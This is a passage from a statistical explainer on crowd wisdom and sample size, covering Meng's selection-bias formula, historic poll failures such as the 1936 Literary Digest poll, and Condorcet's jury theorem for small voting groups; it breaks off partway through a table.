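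Diebold and colleagues also warn against concluding that surveys ask too many people. Their curves are averages over all groups of a given size, but the best and worst groups have very different errors, as they show with 40 simulated forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An organiser draws only one group and doesn't know whether it is a good one. In the real survey, the economists' growth forecasts for a given quarter have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the mean of five chosen at random would typically be about 0.8 points from the mean of all 40. That difference is small compared with a shared error of nearly 4 points, but large enough to matter to someone comparing one quarter's forecast with the last.

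### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. It combines their answers into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Some questions attract a handful of people and others attract hundreds, so one might try to compare the two kinds of question.

Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* compares the number of forecasters with accuracy on 626 yes-or-no questions, using the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling in the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so the data are compatible with no relationship. In a separate comparison, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* reports a correlation of only about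 −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the Brier score.

Popular questions may be easier, and averaging alone can't explain a slope of 0.012. If an organiser averages k forecasts drawn at random, the expected Brier score is a fixed amount plus v/k, where v is the variance of the forecasts. For probabilities, v is at most 0.25, which requires half the crowd to answer 0% and half 100%. Even then, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would improve the score by only 0.029, whereas the slope implies an improvement of 0.048. With a more realistic standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging would contribute about 0.005. This calculation is exact for means and only approximate for Metaculus' weighted median, but the gap is large. If the slope is real, most of it must come from differences between the questions.

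Following the same questions as they gain forecasters avoids that problem, but later forecasters have more news to go on. On 163 Metaculus questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. The middle half of the forecasts on a question typically spanned about 20 percentage points, which suggests that averaging accounts for at most a third of the improvement.

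The cleaner method is to draw random groups of forecasters from the same question, as Diebold and colleagues did with economists. *More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023) used Metaculus questions that had at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their life. For each question and group size, it drew 5,000 random groups, computed the community prediction each would have produced, and averaged the scores. Larger groups did better on most questions, and the gain was roughly logarithmic. Going from 100 forecasters to 200 improved the Brier score by almost as large a percentage as going from 10 to 20. The scores also became steadier, especially as groups grew to about 30 forecasters.

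A logarithmic gain, in which each doubling of the group brings the same improvement, is puzzling because the formula implies that each doubling should bring half the improvement of the one before. If the forecasts were weighted equally and averaged, repeatedly drawing groups from the same question would have to produce that halving. The likeliest explanation is the way Metaculus combines forecasts. If recent forecasts get most of the weight, a group of 100 behaves like a much smaller one and has more to gain from growing. A large group is also more likely to contain some very recent, better informed forecasts, which is why nikos thinks the analysis somewhat overstates the benefit. Measuring the improvement in percentages adds to the confusion, since a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The result is decent evidence that extra forecasters still help beyond the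 first ten, but weak evidence about how much.

In a prediction contest, *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* found that the largest gains came from the first few randomly chosen participants.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, offer newer and larger datasets, but these are harder to interpret. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that on Manifold, which uses play money, the markets with the most trading were no more accurate than others, and were less accurate early on. But trading volume isn't a count of people, and heavily traded questions differ from obscure ones, just as popular Metaculus questions do. A count of traders would also mislead. *Prediction Market Accuracy*, a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues that The Jerusalem Post summarised in 2026, covers 1.72 million accounts on the betting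 site Polymarket. It reports that about 3% of the traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome. If that is right, the k that matters in such a market is a small and unknown fraction of the accounts.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied several ways of combining forecasts to the Good Judgment Project's data. It split each method's benefit into less noise, less bias and better use of the information scattered among forecasters. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, while markets and some statistical methods gained in all three ways. Averaging treats all disagreement as noise, even when one person disagrees because they know something the others don't. So b² + ρσ² is a floor for averages, and a different method may get below it with the same people.

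### Flocks of swallows

If a flock sets its course by some sort of average of its members' headings, larger flocks should fly straighter. Biologists call this the many-wrongs effect. *The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds* (Morford, Lewin and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 23 years of weather radar data from the Great Lakes region of the United States. Swallows and martins there leave their roosts together around dawn and show up on radar as expanding rings. The researchers tracked 13,577 flocks, most of them with 1,000 to 10,000 birds, and estimated each flock's size from the strength of the radar echo.

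On average the flocks headed south-east, roughly toward their wintering grounds. Larger flocks kept slightly closer to that direction. The correlation between flock size and error was −0.067, or −0.073 after correcting for wind. The standard deviation of headings was 81.7° for the smallest quarter of flocks and 70.4° for the largest quarter. Accuracy improved most with size among small flocks and less among larger ones, as expected from the formula. The pattern also held late in the season, when nearly all the birds were tree swallows, so a changing mix of species doesn't explain it.

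Each flock had thousands of birds, yet flock headings scattered by more than 70°. If single birds had independent errors of around 90°, the average of 1,000 of them would be off by only about 3°. Nearly all of the variation must therefore be common to the birds in a flock, or else only a few birds set the course. The shared influence doesn't appear to be wind, because the headings were just as scattered after the researchers subtracted it. The researchers also can't rule out other reasons for the better aim of large flocks. They measured error from the crowd centre, the average heading of the whole population, so their method would not detect it if all the swallows of the Great Lakes leaned 10° too far east.

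### When to stop asking

Diminishing returns make it possible to work out when another answer is no longer worth its price. Going from k people to k + 1 lowers the mean squared error by

(1 − ρ)σ² / (k(k + 1))

The organiser should keep asking people as long as the next person would reduce the squared error by more than the increase the organiser would accept to avoid asking them. Suppose that σ² = 100, ρ = 0.5, there is no shared lean, and the organiser would accept one extra unit of squared error to avoid asking one more person.

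| People asked | Mean squared error | Gain from the last person | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | – | 101.00 |
| 2 | 75.00 | 25.00 | 77.00 |
| 4 | 62.50 | 4.17 | 66.50 |
| 6 | 58.33 | 1.67 | 64.33 |
| 7 | 57.14 | 1.19 | 64.14 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 0.89 | 64.25 |
| 12 | 54.17 | 0.38 | 66.17 |

Asking a seventh person is worth 1.19 and costs 1. Asking an eighth is worth only 0.89, so the organiser should stop at seven. The best number to ask is approximately √((1 − ρ)σ²/c), where c is the cost of asking one person. Here that is √50, or about 7.1. Because of the square root, the answer is not very sensitive to the inputs. With independent errors the organiser would stop at ten, and with ρ = 0.9 at three. If asking cost a tenth as much, the number would rise only from seven to 22. Asking five people or ten instead of seven would also raise the total of error and asking cost by less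 than one unit.

Published recommendations fall in the same range. In *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019) cite Hogarth as finding limited gains beyond 8 to 12 people. In their intelligence-test experiment, described earlier, they paid online workers five cents an answer, and the gain per dollar was largest when they bought two extra answers per question.

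The organiser can apply the rule without knowing ρ, because (1 − ρ)σ² is the variance of people's answers to the same question, which anyone can estimate from the first few answers (dividing by one less than their number). But this means the rule doesn't depend on how wrong the crowd is. At a cost of one unit per person, an organiser consulting the tree-guessers with the faulty rule of thumb would find that they agreed closely and stop after two, with an estimate about 20 years too low. To learn ρ itself, the organiser needs past questions with known answers, and can then use the ratio from Diebold and colleagues' proof.

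The formula works only if the average squared error stabilizes as questions accumulate, and a few enormous misses can prevent that. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that the percentage errors of real expert panels have very fat tails, meaning that huge misses are far more common than under a bell curve. Panels with more experts tended to do better on a measure of statistical accuracy but had worse average percentage errors. Different panels answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that the extra experts caused the larger errors. With such errors, a median or geometric mean would be safer than a plain mean.

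Once adding another similar person gains little, the organiser can look for a different sort of person. Hogarth showed that a new expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can help more than one with a better individual record. The average estimate of six people from the example has a mean squared error of 58.3. A seventh person like them lowers it to 57.1, and adding more such people could never bring it below 50. If the seventh is instead an outsider with twice the squared error of each of the others, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the group's mean squared error falls to 46.9. The outsider remains the better choice until the outsider's squared error is seven times that of each of the others, which means a typical miss of 26 against their 10.

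## What happens when the people asked lean one way?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the organiser picks people at random. A random group can still lean one way by chance, but this is less likely in a larger group. If the recruiting method favours people with certain answers, a larger group is more likely to lean towards those answers.

### A lopsided draw

Suppose that a fifth of a large crowd gives answers higher than everyone else's, perhaps because these people misread the question. In a group with an odd number of people, the median comes from this bloc only if the bloc makes up more than half of the group. In a random group of five, that takes at least three people from the bloc, and the probability is

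10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. In a random 25 it takes at least 13, and the probability drops to about 0.04%. The table gives the chance that the bloc holds the median.

| People asked | Bloc of 20%, random draw | Bloc of 40%, random draw | Bloc of 20%, five times as likely to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 58% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 60% |
| 9 | 2% | 27% | 63% |
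| 25 | 0.04% | 15% | 71% |
| 101 | under 1 in a billion | 2% | 87% |

With random draws, a bigger group always helps, although it takes far more people to outvote a bloc of 40%. In the last column, the organiser takes whoever replies, and members of the bloc reply five times as often as other people. The bloc is a fifth of the crowd but supplies five-ninths of the replies, so the more replies come in, the more likely it is that the median reply comes from the bloc.

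A mean has no such threshold. If the bloc's guesses are 100 lb higher than the others' on average, each member of the bloc in a group of five raises the group's mean by 20 lb. The bloc also raises the whole crowd's mean by 20 lb, so groups with two or more members of the bloc come out higher than the crowd on average. About 26% of random groups of five have that many.

### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for how far a lopsided subset's mean is from the crowd's. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows,

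subset mean − crowd mean = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the crowd's answers to this question. If everyone agrees, σ is zero and any subset gives the crowd mean.

Here, f is the share of the crowd whose answers the organiser ends up with, so people who ignore an invitation count as not asked. The middle factor is 0 when everybody answers, 1 when half do and about 10 when 1% do.

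To get r, give every member of the crowd a 1 if the organiser has their answer and a 0 if not. Then r is the correlation, across the whole crowd, between these numbers and people's answers. It is positive if people with high answers are over-represented and negative if they are under-represented. (It has nothing to do with the r in Hogarth's formula, which measured an expert's skill.)

The formula follows from writing the covariance between the 1s and 0s and the answers in two ways. First, it is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is a person's answer if the organiser has it and zero otherwise, so its average is f times the subset mean. The covariance is therefore f × (subset mean − crowd mean). Second, the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Setting the two expressions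 equal and dividing by f gives the formula. The proof holds however the organiser found the people.

The formula can be checked on the five tree-guessers with nothing in common, who guessed 60, 75, 90, 105 and 120 years. Asking only the last two gives a mean of 112.5, which is 22.5 above the crowd mean of 90. Multiplying r (0.866), the middle factor (√(0.6/0.4) = 1.225) and σ (21.2) also gives 22.5.

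In a random draw, r averages zero and its square averages 1/(N − 1), so its typical size is 1/√(N − 1). Putting that size into the formula gives the standard error from earlier, including the finite population correction. In a crowd of 10,000, chance alone typically produces an r of about 0.01 in either direction.

Now suppose 100 of those 10,000 people answer and r is 0.05. The middle factor is √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95, so the subset's mean is 0.05 × 9.95 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations too high. If the crowd is guessing the weight of an ox and σ is 75 lb, the subset's mean is 37 lb too high. The mean of 100 randomly chosen people would typically be off by 7.5 lb.

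Four random people would typically miss the crowd mean by σ/√4, which is also half a standard deviation, so the lopsided 100 are worth about four. In general,

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) r²)

and here that is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.0025), or 4.04. In the previous section, the effective sample size was a discount for errors that people share, and it measured accuracy against the truth. This one is a discount for selection and measures accuracy against the crowd mean.

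When so few people answer, even a correlation (r) of 0.05 means a strong lean. Suppose half the crowd would answer yes and half no. For r to be 0.05, about 75 of the 100 replies must be yes. If all 100 were yes, r would be only 0.1.

Much weaker leans can still greatly reduce the accuracy of large samples. Meng supposes that the polls before the 2016 US presidential election together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If voters were evenly split, and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters replied compared with 1.05% of everyone else, r would be −0.005. The polls would understate Trump's support by 2.5 percentage points, and their 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

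### What the formula leaves open

Meng's formula holds for whatever answers the organiser has, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the organiser collects more, because r may change.

Suppose the organiser in the yes-or-no example goes on to collect 1,000 replies, and yes people are still three times as likely to reply as no people. The replies are now 750 yes and 250 no. The mean is still half a standard deviation too high, so the 1,000 replies are still only about as accurate as a random sample of four, and r has risen from 0.05 to 0.17. Someone who assumed that r would stay at 0.05 would have expected the error to shrink to 0.15 standard deviations.

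If the selection bias stays the same as more people reply, the effective sample size can't exceed (σ/selection bias)², where σ is the standard deviation of individual estimates. This limit is 4 for a bias of half a standard deviation, 25 for a fifth and 100 for a tenth. Five people chosen at random therefore give a better estimate, on average, than any number of volunteers with a bias of half a standard deviation.

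Meng also derives what he calls the law of large populations. If r stays the same, the error, measured in units of a random sample's standard error, grows with the square root of the crowd's size. The algebra is right, but the condition is hard to meet. For 100 replies from an evenly divided crowd of a million, r can't be more than 0.01, so it couldn't stay at 0.05, its value in the crowd of 10,000.

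The organiser also cannot work out r from the replies, since everyone who replied has a 1. Calculating r requires the crowd mean, which would make the survey unnecessary, so the organiser has to guess it from similar cases. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes r as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls. That is fair if the budget and question are fixed, but an analyst who controls r may still not know its value.

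The formula is still useful for comparing sources. Meng asks whether to trust a random survey of 1% of a population, with a 60% response rate, or a self-reported database that covers 80% of the population. The database is more accurate unless its r is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the database covers only half the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times.

Lopsided samples also make the usual margins of error misleading. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. If the sample leans by half a standard deviation, an interval from 16 people contains the crowd mean about half the time. An interval from 100 people is narrower and contains it about once in 700 tries.

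### Two million postcards

Elections are good tests of selection bias because officials later count the whole crowd's votes. Crowd bias doesn't complicate the test, because the pollster is trying to estimate the vote itself.

The most famous failure is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932, according to the teaching website History Matters. The magazine mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people in telephone directories and on car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. President Franklin Roosevelt got 42.9% of the poll's votes for him and his Republican challenger, Alf Landon. In the election, Roosevelt got 62.5% of the votes for the two men.

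About 45.6 million people voted, and Meng's formula gives a correlation, r, of about 0.09 between supporting Landon and returning a ballot to the magazine. The magazine's 2.3 million ballots for the two candidates were therefore only as accurate as a random sample of about six voters.

DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* recounts that the pollster George Gallup predicted Roosevelt's win from a survey of about 50,000 people. From a survey of only 3,000, Gallup also predicted that the *Digest* would put Roosevelt at 44%, one point away from its actual figure. With 3,000 replies the sampling error is already below one percentage point, so the magazine's other two million ballots could add little precision, and they had the same lean.

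Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, disputes the usual textbook view that the mailing list was to blame because people with telephones and cars were richer and more Republican. Lusinchi used a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After Lusinchi adjusted the answers to match the election result and the magazine's own figures, people with a telephone, a car or both favoured Roosevelt by a small majority, although those with both preferred Landon.

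After adjustment, 56.6% of the 764 people in the survey who had received a ballot supported Roosevelt. So the mailing list accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and the difference between those who replied and those who didn't accounts for the other 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters sent their ballots back, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

The exact split is uncertain. People were recalling a postcard from the previous autumn, and 64% of recipients said they had returned it when the true figure was 24%. Gallup's interviewers also filled quotas instead of choosing people at random. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier made a rough calculation from the same survey without these adjustments, and he attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. But both analyses imply that Roosevelt would have won the poll if everyone had replied. The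 magazine's own results also point to non-response, because in three cities, including Chicago, it had mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, and the results there were as wrong as elsewhere.

The Literary Digest's editors had plenty of warning before 1936 that their polls could lean, but not of how much. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, compared the magazine's last four presidential polls with the results in each state. On average, the polls overstated the Republican share by 4.9 points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. Subtracting each state's error at the previous election would have improved the 1928 forecast, overcorrected the 1932 one and fallen far short in 1936.

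### Counting vaccinations

In 2021, two large online surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, collected about 75,000 in each round. Bradley and colleagues (2021) compared both with official records in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. By late May, the Delphi-Facebook survey put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the true figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Household Pulse was 14 points too high. A much smaller Axios-Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 carefully recruited respondents, was typically off by about one point that spring.

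With an error of 17 points, the 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten adults, although r was only about 0.01. If everyone answered honestly, vaccinated adults must have been about twice as well represented as unvaccinated adults to produce the 70% result.

The survey's designers object to that assumption, among other things. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the survey overstated vaccination but point out that r, calculated this way, also includes any error from false answers. If some people said they'd had a vaccine when they hadn't, better recruiting would not fix that error.

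They also argue that they built the survey to detect changes quickly and compare places, but critics judged it on a different task. A lean that is similar everywhere largely cancels out of a comparison. To test this, they ranked the states by vaccination rate, first using the survey and then using official data. The two rankings matched poorly in March, when the states hardly differed, but well by early May. In simulations, a random sample needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did that summer. Over the same months, r for the national figure was getting worse.

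Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern in India. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 responses a week, but it typically overestimated the adult vaccination rate by 39 percentage points. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Its effective sample size was about two, meaning that a week of responses estimated the rate about as accurately as a random sample of two people. For estimating the change in the rate since the previous week, the effective sample size was about 1,900. In the US, it was 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the weekly change.

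A telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians was also typically 16 points off, making it only as accurate as a random sample of nine people. Yet the survey had a random element and, after weighting, its respondents closely matched the census on education and city living. So a small, more careful survey isn't necessarily accurate either.

The Indian results also show why it is risky to compare r between surveys. The Indian estimate missed by about 0.8 standard deviations and the American one by about 0.3, yet r was only 0.0040 in India against 0.0079 in the US, and Yang and colleagues conclude that selection was more biased in the US. The Indian r was smaller because the survey reached a far smaller share of adults, about one in 50,000 each week against roughly one in 1,200 in the US. The gap in standard deviations is a better guide for an organiser who wants to know how lopsided a group is.

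### The 2024 election

Pollsters now try to avoid the *Digest*'s mistake by choosing respondents who resemble the population. The Cooperative Election Study interviewed 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election, picking them from an online panel to match the adult population on traits such as sex and race. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared each state's answers with its votes. Chooi left out the survey's final weights, which use the election result and so were not available beforehand.

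In the raw answers, Trump's share was typically 13 points too low, and Kamala Harris's was off by 5 points. The average r for Trump was −0.0044, almost the same as the −0.0045 that Meng found in the 2016 edition of the study. Matching people on visible traits evidently left a difference between Trump voters who answer surveys and those who don't.

Some of the 13 points arose because about 13% of respondents named another candidate, weren't sure or didn't plan to vote, which lowers the main candidates' shares compared with their shares of the votes cast. Among likely voters, the r for Trump was −0.0030 and the typical error was 11 points. Undecided voters don't explain the rest, because Trump's share would still have been too low if all of them had chosen him.

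Chooi calculates that the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, were each as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 27 voters. The figures fit a single average r applied to every state. If that is how they were calculated, they are not really 50 separate measurements, and they differ only because the study reached a slightly larger share of voters in some states than in others. With the r for likely voters, a typical state's sample would be as accurate as a random sample of about 40.

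The study's error on Trump's vote share, measured in random-sample standard errors, grew roughly with the square root of the number of voters in a state, as the law of large populations predicts. The study reached a similar share of voters in every state, so the big states had the largest samples and the smallest standard errors. An error of the same number of percentage points is therefore many more standard errors in California than in Wyoming, and the pattern doesn't mean that the study was further off in big states.

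The study had 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania. Chooi estimates that it would have needed about 130,000 to be as accurate as a random sample of 1,000 voters. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that r would stay the same as the sample grew. If Trump voters remained as reluctant to reply, no number of extra respondents would be enough.

Correcting the raw 2024 answers with the r from 2016 cut the typical error on Trump from 13 points to 5. Much the same idea would have failed the *Digest* in 1936, and Chooi warns that it may fail again if the lean changes. (Pollsters more often give extra weight to under-represented groups, which has its own difficulties.)

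### When a lean helps

Unlike a vote, a crowd's estimate of a fact can be wrong even if everyone is asked. If the whole crowd is biased, a subset that leans the opposite way may offset some of that bias.

Suppose a crowd's mean guess of an ox's weight is 20 lb too low. Leaving chance aside, a subset that leans 15 lb higher than the crowd will be only 5 lb too low, and one that leans 35 lb higher will be 15 lb too high, which is still an improvement. A subset that leans 50 lb higher will be 30 lb too high, which is worse than the crowd. The lean helps if it opposes the crowd's bias and is less than twice as large. Choosing people for their skill is one way to try to get such a lean.

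This works only if the organiser knows which way the crowd is wrong. Call the crowd bias b and the size of the lean s. If the lean is equally likely to help or hurt, the average squared error is

½(b − s)² + ½(b + s)² = b² + s²

so a lean in an unknown direction adds s² on average. The organiser needs to be more than ½ + s/(4b) sure of the direction for the gamble to pay, taking both as positive sizes. With a lean as large as the crowd bias, that means more than 75% sure. With a lean half as large, 62.5% is enough.

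An organiser can use past questions with known answers to find out which way people lean. The online workers who guessed people's weights from photographs, for example, tended to guess too close to their own weight. An organiser could ask heavier workers about a photograph of someone heavy, since they would probably guess higher and offset some of the error. The same workers would make the estimate worse if the person in the photograph were light.

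Whether it helps to ask people who lean high or people who lean low can depend on how the organiser combines the answers. In Kao and colleagues' experiment with jars of objects, the crowd's mean tended to be too high and its median too low. Asking only people who guess slightly high would therefore tend to improve the median but worsen the mean.

Leans can also cancel by accident, which can make a poll look more reliable than it is. This may have happened to the *Literary Digest* in 1932, when its average error was only 0.3 points. One explanation for its failure in 1936 is that people who want to remove a president are more likely to return a ballot than people who are content. In 1932 the president was a Republican, so angry Democrats could have made up for a mailing list that leaned Republican. In 1936 the president was a Democrat, so both leans would have favoured Landon, the Republican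 challenger.

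## When can a small random group beat the whole crowd?

If the organiser takes the mean of the answers and judges it by squared error, a random subset can beat the whole crowd only by luck, and its average error over many draws is larger than the crowd's. A small group can have a real advantage if the organiser takes a majority vote instead, or counts only near-exact answers as successes.

### Why a mean does best with everyone in it

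The mean squared error of a random subset's mean is the squared crowd bias plus the chance term from the first section. The chance term is zero when everyone answers, so a smaller random subset can't have a lower mean squared error than the whole crowd. The two errors are equal only if everyone gives the same estimate.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) gives an argument that also covers the sizes in between. Suppose three people guess the age of a 90-year-old tree at 60, 75 and 120 years. Their mean is 85, which has a squared error of 25. Leaving out one person at a time gives means of 97.5, 90 and 67.5, with squared errors of 56.25, 0 and 506.25. One pair is exactly right, but the average squared error over the three pairs is 187.5, so an organiser who drops someone at random should expect a larger squared error.

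This works for any guesses. The mean of k guesses is the average of the k means you get by leaving out each person in turn, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. The same argument holds for any convex measure of error, such as absolute error or the Brier score. A measure is convex if the error of the midpoint of two answers is never larger than the average of their errors.

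The person left out has to be chosen at random. If the third person always copies the first, the organiser does better by leaving out the copier, because the mean of all three counts one guess twice. If guesses are unbiased with variance σ², the expected squared error is 0.56σ² for the mean of all three and 0.50σ² for the mean of two independent guesses. But an organiser who doesn't know who is copying will sometimes drop the independent person, so a random pair does worse than all three, with an average squared error of 0.67σ².

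### Counting only near-exact answers

Some measures of success aren't convex. Mattei and Garreau used data collected by Simoiu and colleagues, in which about 450 people predicted the audience rating, out of 100, of each of 20 forthcoming films. For three of the films, Mattei and Garreau drew random groups of 1 to 50 people. The average squared error fell as the groups grew for all three films. They also tried two measures on which a huge miss counts little more than a large one. Larger groups still did better on these measures for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's mean was within 10 points of the eventual rating. They did worse for the other two films, where the crowd's mean was further from the rating.

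An even simpler measure is whether an estimate comes within 5% of the truth. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* uses it for the three tasks mentioned at the start, all with students at the University of São Paulo. In the first, 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar. The jar held 636, and their mean guess was 531. The researchers then drew 10,000 random groups of each size from these guesses. Groups of five came within 5% most often, 14% of the time. A single student was more likely to come within 5% than a group of 20 or more, and the mean of all 105 guesses fell outside that range.

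Small groups were more likely to come within 5% of the true count because the spread of the guesses affected their means more. An estimate that close had to fall between 604 and 668 candies, at least 73 above the crowd's mean. The mean of five students typically differed from the crowd's by about 97 candies, enough to reach that range fairly often, while the mean of 40 typically differed by only 28. If the groups' means follow a bell curve, the chance of success is about 15% for a group of five, 5% for 20 and under 1% for 40.

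The other two tasks had 139 students. Their mean guess for a paper strip of 22.4 cm was 22.0 cm. A single student had a 30% chance of coming within 5% of the length, and the chance rose steadily with group size. As a group, the same students guessed 561 pages for a book of 784, and the results resembled those for the jar. So a limited group did better than the whole crowd only when the centre of the crowd's guesses lay outside the range that counted as success.

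The best group size therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of range. If the researchers had accepted estimates within 20%, the whole crowd would have been certain to succeed on the jar, because its mean was 16.5% too low. Groups of five were occasionally almost exact, but they were also sometimes far off. Their typical miss was about 143 candies, against 105 for the whole crowd. A small group is the better choice in a contest that rewards only near-exact answers, but a shopkeeper deciding how many candies to order would do better to ask everybody.

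### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for small groups is stronger when an answer can only be right or wrong, not close. The standard result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member independently has a probability a of voting for the correct one. As the group grows, its accuracy rises toward 100% if a is above one half and falls toward zero if a is below one half.

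If each person has a 60% chance of being right (a = 0.6), a majority vote is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. With a = 0.4, the figures are 35%, 15% and 2%.

To see why, add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the verdict only if one side was ahead by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. They turn a wrong verdict into a right one with probability a², and a right one into a wrong one with probability (1 − a)². Write the original group size as 2m − 1, and let C be the number of ways to choose m people from it. Multiplying by the chances of the two close votes and subtracting gives

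change in accuracy = C × (a(1 − a))^m × (2a − 1)

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly the last, which is positive if a is above one half and negative if a is below it. The theorem requires odd-sized groups because even-sized groups can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a group of four is exactly as accurate as a group of three.

For a random subset of a large crowd, *a* is the share of the whole crowd that would answer a given question correctly. The random draw makes the votes on a single question independent, even if everyone in the crowd reads the same newspaper. The newspaper affects *a*, which may be 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on the next.

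The whole crowd's verdict on a question is either right or wrong, so a small random group can beat it only on questions that most of the crowd gets wrong. On those questions, a single random person has the best chance of being right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews extensions of Condorcet's jury theorem to voters whose errors are correlated. In one extension, from 1993, strong positive correlation can keep a majority's accuracy from approaching certainty as the group grows.

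The one-half threshold applies only when there are two options. If 40% of a crowd picks the right answer and 20% picks each of three wrong ones, the right answer wins easily in a large vote. Adding voters reduces accuracy only if some wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

### Mostly easy questions, with some surprises

Committees make many decisions and can't always tell beforehand which ones will mislead most people. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) used simulations and mathematics to work out which committee size is most accurate over a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A hard task here is one on which the average member does worse than a coin toss. They published a fuller version in the journal *Decision* in 2016.

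Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, and members get these right 90% of the time. The other 40% are hard, and members get those right 40% of the time.

| People voting | Right on easy tasks | Right on hard tasks | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

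A group of three performs best, and a single person does better than a group of 25. Very large groups get every easy task right and every hard task wrong.

The formula for adding two voters explains the peak. Each extra pair helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones. The formula multiplies by a(1 − a) once more for each added pair, and this factor is 0.09 for easy tasks and 0.24 for hard ones, so the gain shrinks much faster than the loss. When the group grows from one voter to three, easy tasks add 4.3 points to overall accuracy and hard tasks subtract 1.9. From three to five, the gain is 1.2 points and the loss is 1.4.

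Since a(1 − a) shrinks as a moves away from one half, the loss eventually exceeds the gain whenever a is further above one half on easy tasks than below it on hard ones. Galesic and colleagues call such a mixture of tasks "friendly". *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) gives the same condition for majority votes among repeated answers from a language model.

In an unfriendly mixture, a medium-sized group is never the most accurate. For example, if 60% of tasks are easy, and each member is right 60% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, then one person is right 40% of the time overall and a very large crowd is right 60% of the time.

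A friendly mixture doesn't guarantee that a group will beat one person, even when most tasks are easy. Galesic and colleagues say that moderate-sized groups are best whenever both conditions hold, but there are exceptions. If members are right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and 55% of tasks are easy, one person is right 58.5% of the time, three people 58.1%, and larger groups less often still. For three people to beat one, the accuracy they gain on easy tasks must outweigh what they lose on hard ones, which here would require about 57% of tasks to be easy.

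In *Social learning strategies*, Galesic applies the theory to four sets of real tasks: election forecasts, medical diagnoses, economic forecasts and general-knowledge questions. All four mixtures of easy and hard tasks were friendly. The best group size depends on the share of easy tasks, which the table assumes, for illustration, is 70% in every set. At that share, a very large crowd would be right 70% of the time.

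| Task set | Member accuracy, easy | Member accuracy, hard | One person overall | Best size | Best size overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% | 72% | 5 | 76% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% | 69% | 9 | 78% |
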